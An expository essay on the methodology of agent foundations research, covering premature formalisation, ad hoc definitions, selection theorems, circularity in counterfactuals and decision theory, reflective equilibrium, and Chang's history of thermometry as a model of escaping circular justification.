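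Theories of rational choice seem to show a similar agreement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from lotteries, Savage from acts and states, and Jeffrey and Bolker from propositions, and all arrived at expected utility. But they all assumed that an agent can compare any two options. Their agreement shouldn't persuade someone who can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album, because they all ruled out her position at the start. Agreement between definitions is good evidence only about what they don't all assume. Even the agreement between Church and Turing, who both had step-by-step procedures in mind, doesn't refute people who think a machine might compute in some other way.

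Definitions of agency differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent. But researchers proposed them to answer partly different questions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that there is no fact about agency to discover.

### Formalising too soon

Agent foundations researchers have few theorems of this kind, and some of their advice is about how to work. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who has a PhD in theoretical computer science, warned against what he called obsessive formalization, in which a researcher hurries to write down a definition, because mathematics feels more like real work than talking, and then studies the definition instead of the idea. Wentworth had pointed out that Shimi made this mistake with goal-directedness, the property of acting in pursuit of goals, and Shimi admitted it.

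Shimi recommends imagining that a definition has failed and trying to work out where. He had recently looked for cases in which his own account of goal-directedness barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The attributions that McGregor and colleagues allow fail this demanding test, since an observer can say that the thermostat wants to reach 20°C or that it wants to get away from 20°C.

He also suggests making several toy models that contradict each other, since a researcher who has two can't adopt one without further thought. This seems to be the most useful part of his advice for someone worried about begging the question. For example, in Newcomb's problem, the table that makes taking both boxes look obviously right is much less convincing beside the one that Brams proposed.

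Shimi warned researchers not to judge a definition by its elegance. Leaving out an important detail of the concept counts against a definition, however elegant it is. He meant this advice for people with mathematical training, and told philosophers and social scientists to try more mathematics. Wentworth added that a researcher should start with one use for a concept, work out what that use requires, and repeat this for at least three uses before looking for a single definition. He compared this to triangulating a point on a map.

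In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Shimi says that what matters is "deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Pearl's theory of causation, Muehlhauser's main example of turning philosophy into mathematics, had cleared up a confusion, not merely formalised something. Shimi answered that Garrabrant had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions. So even a formalisation that clears up a great deal of confusion can contain an assumption that someone later has reason to doubt.

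### Ad hoc definitions

Wentworth explained his worry about definitions with an invented story. Engineers at a telephone company want to ensure that a signal their enemy can see contains no information about a secret message. They measure information by the correlation coefficient and design the system so that the correlation is zero, but the enemy still reads the messages.

A signal can be uncorrelated with a secret and still help an enemy guess it. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the visible signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero if the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. The average of X is 0, so the product of the averages is 0. Since XY = X³, the average of XY is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3, which is also 0, so the correlation is zero. But if the enemy sees 0, he knows the secret, and if he sees 1, he has only two possibilities left.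 Seeing the signal raises his overall chance of guessing correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, gives the right answer here. It is the number of bits that knowing Y saves, on average, when we want to specify X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

H measures uncertainty in bits. There are three equally likely secrets, so H(X) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. After the enemy sees Y, he has no uncertainty a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, so H(X given Y) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The mutual information is therefore about 0.92 bits. Correlation misses this because it measures only how well a straight line fits X and Y.

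Wentworth argues that the engineers' choice of correlation was ad hoc. Correlation has some of the properties that a measure of information should have, but so do many other formulas, and the engineers had no reason to pick this one. He compares reasons for a definition to equations, and says we need enough of them to leave only one solution. Variance, the usual measure of spread, can also look ad hoc, because it isn't obvious why we should square each number's distance from the average. One commenter justified the squaring by pointing out that when we add up many independent random quantities of the same kind, their variance determines how spread out the total is, while their average unsquared distance does not.

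Other commenters pointed out that mutual information does not always match what we mean by information either. If the signal is a scrambled version of the message that nobody could unscramble in practice, the two share a lot of mutual information but the message is safe. Learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is odd gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but only the second helps someone estimate the number's size. Mutual information is the right concept for guaranteeing that even an enemy with unlimited computing power learns nothing, but other purposes may need other concepts.

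We can expose an arbitrary formula by asking for reasons that rule out every alternative, but this test doesn't show whether the reasons themselves are contested. For example, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave no alternative to expected utility, but someone with a preferential gap, who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, still rejects the completeness axiom.

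### Surviving optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth asks for definitions that still work when someone tries very hard to exploit them, which he calls "True Names". In his story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones. When the planners reward total weight instead, it produces a few huge ones. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Wentworth's test for a definition is to show, by proof and by experiment, that anything that satisfies it also has the other properties we expect of the concept.

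Zero mutual information passes this test, unlike correlation. An enemy can't learn anything about the message from a signal that shares no information with it, however clever he is. But he may learn something from a source the engineers forgot, such as the system's power consumption, so somebody still has to decide which signals to include.

The test is harder to apply to value. Suppose a machine that maximises the total good breaks people's promises for them whenever a food bank could do slightly more with the time. Ana thinks the machine has gone badly wrong and that its definition of "good" must be poor. Her colleague thinks it is doing exactly what it should. The engineers and their enemy would never disagree like this about whether he had read a message. So optimisation can expose a poor fit when both sides recognise the result as a failure. Otherwise it only gives them a more vivid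 example to disagree about, though that may still change somebody's mind, because people sometimes accept a principle until they see what follows from it.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth has also proposed a way to avoid choosing a definition of agency in advance. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he suggests asking what kind of agent would result from a selection process such as evolution, AI training or competition for profit. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others. From a selection theorem, we could learn something about the designs that are kept, such as whether one utility function can represent their goals.

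One of his examples is a rule for gamblers that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands her way 60 per cent of the time. To maximise her expected wealth, she should bet everything each time, but then her first loss ruins her, and her chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 1 in 10²². Under Kelly's rule, she bets a fifth of her money each time. If she wins 60 rounds and loses 40, she ends with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5 times what she started with. So in the long run, we should expect the richest gamblers to be the ones who bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth.

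The result depends on what the process selects for. Suppose that half a million gamblers follow Kelly's rule and half a million bet everything each round, and that after ten rounds a casino promotes the thousand richest. About 3,000 of those who bet everything will have won every round and have 1,024 times their original stake. Nobody following Kelly's rule can have more than 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times theirs, so the casino will promote only gamblers who bet everything. The coin is the same in both cases, and only the time and method of selection differ.

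Researchers don't always state such assumptions. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* observes that existing results usually leave implicit which agents will survive. Wentworth thinks the known coherence theorems have major problems of this kind, and that many of them assume the agent has no internal state. An agent with internal state, such as a memory of what it has turned down, may be best described by several utility functions. It then avoids any strategy that it could improve by one of them without doing worse by another. *Selection Theorems* presents this as a result about "subagents". We can represent an agent with a gap between the egg and the album in the same way. So whether selection favours complete preferences can depend on whether the theorist lets the agent remember anything.

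Shah, who had argued that coherence alone implies nothing about goals, welcomed the programme. He said theorists could make progress by adding assumptions that are likely to be true, for instance that the agent values some resource, like money, only as a means to other things. Charlie Steiner was more doubtful, and asked what would stop him from describing people's beliefs one way for one purpose and another way for another. Wentworth replied that some descriptions don't fit what they describe. For example, if a caterer knows that either nobody or a hundred people will come, an estimate of "about fifty" is worse than useless.

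Selection theorems are a more promising way than most definitions to avoid begging the question about agency. Someone who doubts that training produces agents with a certain kind of goal can check whether the training rewards what the theorem assumes. So far there is little to check. A later reviewer of the selection theorems proposal thought it valuable, but had seen little further research on it and no good applications of related work.

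The same theorems are less useful for formalising value. Wentworth hopes they will show what form human values take, which would help machines infer those values. But knowing what selection favoured doesn't tell us what is good, or even what people want. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception.

### Checks for a definition

The following checks are this report's own synthesis. No formalisation can pass them once and for all, but each check can reveal a fault that the others miss.

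- Before choosing a formula, list some cases that both sides agree about, and see whether it gets them right.
- Find out whether someone on the other side can state her view in the notation.
- Change each choice that seemed arbitrary, such as the language or the boundary, and see whether the disputed answer changes.
- Agree with the other side on what would count as a failure, and let someone try to produce one.
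- Find the premise that settles the dispute, and look for a reason to accept it that does not depend on the answer.

One definition of goal-directedness counts a system as pursuing a goal if the goal predicts what it does more briefly than a description of its workings would. This correctly includes a woman running for a train, because "she wants to catch the train" is far shorter than any description of her brain. It also correctly excludes the twitching robot. But a program can play perfect noughts and crosses by trying every way the game could continue and picking a move that leads to the best result. That description of its workings is about as short as "it wants to win and plays well", so the definition may not count the program as pursuing a goal, although most people who credit chess programs with goals would say that it does.

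Someone who thinks only conscious beings have goals can't express her view in this notation, which has terms only for behaviour, workings and length. A defender could reply that he only wants to predict what machines will do, and she could accept his definition for that purpose under another name.

The language in which we measure the length of descriptions doesn't affect the result for the woman running for the train, because the difference in length is so large. It could easily decide the result for the thermostat, because "keeps the room at 20°C" is about as long as "turns the heater on below 20°C and off otherwise".

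Both sides would probably agree that the definition has failed if it classifies two programs differently when they always make the same moves for the same reasons. An engineer could cause this by adding thousands of lines of pointless code to the noughts and crosses program. Its workings would then take much longer to describe, so it would start to count as pursuing a goal.

A defender could prevent this trick by using the shortest possible description of the workings. But then a description in terms of a goal could never be shorter, because "does whatever best achieves this goal" is itself a description of how a system works. If he excluded descriptions that mention a goal, he would have to decide whether "picks a move that leads to the best result" mentions a goal or only describes a search. He has no independent way to decide that, because his definition was supposed to answer the same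 question.

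## Is some circularity unavoidable, and when is it harmless?

The definition of goal-directedness failed because its defender already had to know which descriptions mention a goal. Some circularity is probably unavoidable, because people can't examine their most basic concepts without using some of them. A circular argument does little harm if people can still learn from something outside it that they are wrong. Scientists often have evidence that makes this possible, but people arguing about value rarely do.

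Counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen if things were different, are a good test case because every decision theory relies on them. To decide whether "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true, we hold some facts fixed, such as that the match was dry, but not the fact that it stayed unlit. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman tried to say which facts to hold fixed. The natural answer is to hold fixed the facts that would still have been true if I had struck the match, but that is another counterfactual.

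Goodman had the same trouble with laws of nature. Suppose all the coins in my pocket are silver. It doesn't follow that a copper penny would be silver if I put it there, so "all the coins in my pocket are silver" is not a law. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he saw no obvious way to pick out the laws except by saying that they support counterfactuals. Some philosophers analyse laws in terms of counterfactuals and others do the reverse, according to the same encyclopedia. Either analysis can be informative, but someone who understood neither concept could not learn both this way.

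Functional decision theory needs an even harder kind of counterfactual, about what would follow if a procedure gave an output it doesn't give. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Would 7337 − 1048 then be 6288, or would it still be 6289? We have to change some of arithmetic and keep the rest, and there is no generally accepted rule for which parts to keep. The rule "keep whatever would still be true" brings back Goodman's circle, because it relies on a counterfactual itself.

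### Leong's circle

Chris Leong argued that the circularity is unavoidable. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* he asked why people don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. He thought they don't because people who reasoned this way would do worse. But saying so already uses counterfactuals, because we have to imagine what would happen to people who reason in different ways. Someone who treats a certain set of worlds as possible will use the same set to judge other people's reasoning, and will usually approve of those who share it.

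Suppose a writer believes that the world would explode if she published anything. She never publishes, so she never finds out that she is wrong. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI agent with the same problem, set up to expect disaster if it acts. A note under Leong's post suggests that agents could learn which counterfactuals to use by acting and checking their predictions. This would correct the writer if she took the risk, or if she saw other people publish safely and thought her own case was similar. But nobody can observe what would have happened if she had acted differently on the same occasion.

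Leong compared his view to Kant's claim that we bring certain basic concepts to experience and can't step outside them. Unlike Kant, he thought evidence could change these concepts, as relativity changed our ideas of space and time. He admitted he had "almost no idea" how to handle circular reasoning in general.

In January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post about the idea. He anticipated the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify using counterfactuals doesn't show that we need them to understand what counterfactuals are. We can use logic to defend logic, for instance, without concluding that logic makes sense only to people who already accept it. He replied that someone without the concept of a counterfactual could follow rules for manipulating symbols, but couldn't understand what she was doing. Even the rule "if you receive this symbol, write that one" covers symbols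 she may never receive. That is a reasonable point about rules, but it shows only that the concept is hard to do without, not which counterfactuals are true.

One reply in *$1000 USD prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals* was that counterfactuals are not a special case. Philosophers have long known about the problem of the criterion, which is that we need a reliable method to tell which beliefs are true, but we need some true beliefs to tell which methods are reliable. If this is the only circularity here, it is no more of an objection to counterfactuals than to anything else people believe. It also can't help us choose between causal and functional decision theory, because it applies equally to both.

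### Causality and selection

The winner, who writes as tailcalled, tried to reduce the circularity. According to *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), people invented counterfactuals but not causality. The universe began in a highly ordered state and developed according to physical laws. Organisms varied slightly in their DNA, and those that anticipated the effects of their actions left more descendants. We therefore don't have to judge that reasoning about causes is a good way to reason before we can explain why people do it.

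This is progress, because it compares organisms that existed, not imaginary ones. But tailcalled concedes that the circularity "sneaks back a bit" if we say that the organisms left more descendants because they reasoned causally. And although this explains why people have a habit, a habit that helped our ancestors may be wrong for Newcomb's problem, which they presumably never faced.

In the post, tailcalled also sketches a proof for someone deploying an AI. The proof compares two programs that behave alike, except that the first follows causal decision theory in some situations where the second doesn't. In those situations, the first chooses the action with the best expected effects, so its designer should expect it to do better. The proof assumes that the program has unlimited computing power, that the designer cares only about consequences, and that the code affects the world only through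 its outputs. The last assumption is false if a predictor could read the code, for example on a public website. The proof therefore leaves out Newcomb's problem, as tailcalled acknowledges, so a functional decision theorist can accept the proof without changing her mind.

One commenter objected that we already need a decision theory to decide whether one decision theory outperforms another. Another suggested that the worst paradoxes come from self-reference and have little to do with counterfactuals themselves. This seems right about the agent that took $5 instead of $10, since its trouble began when it reasoned about its own choice. Asking what would happen if a battery were always charged doesn't cause the same trouble. Goodman's match example shows that even these simpler counterfactuals are hard to define without circularity, but people seldom disagree about whether a dry match would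 light if struck.

### A designer outside the universe

In *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, Stephen Casper argues that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run, rather than what the agent should choose. If a designer outside the universe sends a program into Newcomb's problem, the predictor will study the program, so the designer's choice of code causes the prediction. A designer who follows causal decision theory will therefore write a program that takes one box.

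Casper concludes that functional decision theory is just what causal decision theory recommends to someone choosing code. On his account, an agent can follow the functional theory without believing that anything affects the past.

Casper also uses the designer to answer MacAskill's objection about Scottish and English players. If the predictor looks only at a trait like nationality or eye colour, changing a program's code would not change the prediction, so the designer should write one that takes both boxes. If the predictor instead watches how the program plays other games, changing the code could change the prediction, even if the predictor never runs the program. Asking whether changing the code would change the prediction is a clearer test than asking whether two machines compute the same function. But the test itself relies on a counterfactual, so it can't explain what counterfactuals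 are to someone who doesn't already understand them.

In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022), Leong asked why we should trust causal decision theory's advice if the argument ends by rejecting causal decision theory. He had put this question to Casper, who answered, "I don't especially care." Leong himself answered that we have to start reasoning from somewhere. He argued that we can move from causal decision theory to functional decision theory and stop there, because the first recommends replacing itself and the second doesn't. He described this as part of a process of reflective equilibrium.

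However, a theory can recommend that we follow a different one without being wrong. A doctor may tell an insomniac to stop trying to fall asleep because trying keeps him awake, but that doesn't mean the insomniac was wrong to want sleep. Similarly, a comment under Casper's post observes that causal decision theorists distinguish the procedure they think most rational from the one that would be most useful to have.

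### Adjusting principles and judgements

Goodman described the method in the 1950s, when he asked how we could justify the rules of logic. We justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. If a rule leads to an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular" (quoted in Freivogel's *Virtuously Circular*), but he thought the circle was a virtuous one.

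John Rawls applied the method to morality and named it reflective equilibrium in "A Theory of Justice" (1971). According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls treated some judgements as "fixed points" at the start, but even these remain open to revision.

Suppose Ana begins with the principle that people should always keep their promises. She also thinks she should miss a promised lunch to take an injured child to hospital. These views conflict, so she adds an exception for emergencies to the principle. Under the revised principle, she should still tend her friend's garden as promised rather than help at the food bank, because the food bank's slight need for her is not an emergency. Her colleague begins with the principle that people should do as much good as possible. He feels uneasy about abandoning the garden, but decides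 this is only because broken promises usually do harm, and disregards the feeling.

Ana and her colleague have each reached an equilibrium, and they still disagree. The method doesn't beg the question against either person, because each can start from their own judgements and revise any of them. But it doesn't give either one a reason to adopt the other's view. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them. That might change Ana's mind or her colleague's, but he did not assume that everyone would reach the same view.

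Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) remark in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers have often invoked reflective equilibrium but have almost never tried to make it formally precise, and they offer a formal model of it. Anyone who formalises it has to decide how much weight to give simple principles compared with the judgements people started with. Ana's colleague gives more weight to simplicity than she does, so if a model fixed these weights, the choice of numbers could settle their argument.

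People can also reach an equilibrium that is mistaken. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman in 1980 that many people commit the gambler's fallacy. A gambler may accept both that black is due after five reds and the rule that a run of one colour makes the other more likely. His rule and his inference fit each other. A long record of the wheel's spins would show him he is wrong, because black comes up no more often after five reds than at other times.

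### A different successor

No such record can settle whether Casper's designer gives the right answer, and a designer inside the world would reach a different one. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a causal decision theorist would build. Suppose Carl, who follows causal decision theory, writes a program at 7 a.m. to play Newcomb's game for him against two predictors. One will study the program at 8 a.m. The other studied Carl at 6 a.m., worked out what program he would write, and has already filled or emptied the box. If both predictors are right 99 per cent of the time, the average winnings are:

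| | Predictor who studies the program at 8 a.m. | Predictor who studied its designer at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Carl's program | Takes one box, gets $990,000 | Takes both, gets $11,000 |
| Program by a functional decision theorist | Takes one box, gets $990,000 | Takes one box, gets $990,000 |

At 7 a.m. Carl can still cause the first predictor to fill his box, so he writes a program that takes one box in that game. He can't change what the second predictor has done, so in the other game he wants the program to take both.

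If Carl's program later writes programs of its own, they will treat 7 a.m. as special too. So his program recommends itself, just as functional decision theory does, and we can't prefer functional decision theory for that reason alone. Casper's designer arrives at functional decision theory only because he chooses the code before anyone has made a prediction, so our assumption about when he chooses determines what he recommends.

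Leong raised part of this problem in the discussion of Casper's post, where he asked why anyone inside the universe should care what a designer outside it would choose. He suggested comparing the designer to someone who programs a robot before sending it into many different situations. The comparison gives an engineer a good reason to take Casper's advice about predictors the robot will meet later. But nobody designed Lena from outside the universe, so applying the advice to her requires the bridge assumption that the rational act is the one the best procedure would produce, which Schwarz and MacAskill reject.

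Casper himself denied that any sensible theory always recommends itself. He imagined a "mind police" that destroys anyone who uses a particular decision theory, so its users would do better to switch. Leong accepted this. So self-recommendation, like winning money, can serve as a test only after people have agreed which problems are fair.

### Thermometers before temperature

In "Inventing Temperature" (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes a circle that scientists did escape. To measure temperature with a column of mercury, we have to know how much mercury expands as it gets hotter, but finding this out by experiment requires measuring the temperature.

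Early instrument makers marked where the mercury stood in freezing and boiling water, and divided the distance into equal parts. They were assuming that mercury expands evenly. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agreed at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read about 44 and the water one about 26.

In the eighteenth century Jean-André Deluc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts to end up halfway between the two temperatures, and mercury came closest to showing this. But he assumed that a degree of warming takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. Like Harsanyi, he assumed what equal steps on a scale are before anyone had an independent way to measure them.

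In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumes much less. Two thermometers of a reliable type should agree when they are in the same place. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault changed the density of the air in them, so he preferred air. His test assumed that a thing has only one temperature at a time, which the defenders of mercury also accepted. The test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable, but it couldn't prove that air expands evenly.

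Scientists also had a rough starting point in their sense of hot and cold. They trusted the first instruments partly because these agreed with what people could feel, and then used the instruments to correct their feelings. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Chang calls this gradual correction "epistemic iteration". Scientists didn't need to begin with a perfect measure, because later measurements could overturn earlier ones.

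We can test a scale of well-being much as Regnault tested thermometers. Suppose we measure Ruth's well-being by asking which certain outcome is as good for her as a coin toss. On the original scale, 25 was as good as a toss between 100 and 0. We can also approach the same point in stages:

- A toss between 100 and 25 should be as good as 56.25 for certain, since the average of √100 and √25 is 7.5.
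- A toss between 25 and 0 should be as good as 6.25 for certain, since the average of √25 and √0 is 2.5.
- A toss between 56.25 and 6.25 should be as good as 25 for certain, since the average of 7.5 and 2.5 is 5.

If Ruth instead says that the last toss is as good as 35, the method has given two different midpoints between 100 and 0, and Sen and Harsanyi could agree that it has failed, whatever well-being is. If she says 25, they could still disagree about whether the scale measures well-being or only her attitude to gambles.

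Physicists could eventually go further, because temperature appears in laws about gases, engines and chemical reactions. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. In a similar way, we might have some reason to trust a scale of well-being if it predicted things that nobody used to construct it, such as which careers people are later glad they chose. But a critic could deny that being glad of a life makes it a good one. We also couldn't use such predictions to decide how to weigh Ruth's well-being against Sam's.

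People's moral judgements would have to play the role that the sense of hot and cold played for thermometers. People do agree about many clear cases, such as that it is bad for a child to burn her hand. But nearly everyone could feel which of two bowls was much hotter, whereas Ana and her colleague disagree about the case they want the theory to settle.

### Staying informal for longer

Some critics think that questions about value and agency should stay informal for longer. One of them accepts that utility theory is worth working on because it may one day improve on our intuitive understanding, but rejects the assumption that it is already an improvement because it is formal. This critic compares utility theory to behaviourism.

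Strict behaviourists tried to explain what animals and people do in terms of stimuli, responses and rewards, without mentioning thoughts. This made psychology more exact but left something out. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When the rats began to find food there, they quickly made as few mistakes as rats that had been getting food all along. They seem to have already learned their way around, which was hard to explain for anyone who thought that animals learn only from reward.

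The critic grants that behaviourism was useful and contributed to the modern understanding of reinforcement learning. But people at the time would have been wrong to give up their ordinary ideas about minds for it. Similarly, utility theory might be worth developing and still mislead us if we make it our main way of thinking about what an advanced AI would want.

Ordinary language carries hidden assumptions too. According to *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, everyday counterfactuals depend on concepts our minds already have, so we shouldn't expect a neat mathematical definition to fit them. If someone asks what would have happened had Lee Harvey Oswald not shot Kennedy, we might imagine that his gun jammed, that he stayed at home, or that he missed and tried again a week later. The answer depends on which of these we imagine, and the question leaves that open. Ana's colleague likewise misled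 her in ordinary language when he asked which outcome was "best".

Nesov told Leong that a rough mathematical model can serve the same purpose as a rough description in words. A model also lets us change one assumption and work out exactly what difference it makes, as Brams did by redrawing the table for Newcomb's problem. But to notice that a formal theory has left something out, we need some other way of describing the same thing. Tolman had such a description in the ordinary idea of knowing one's way around, which he later developed into the more exact idea of a "cognitive map".
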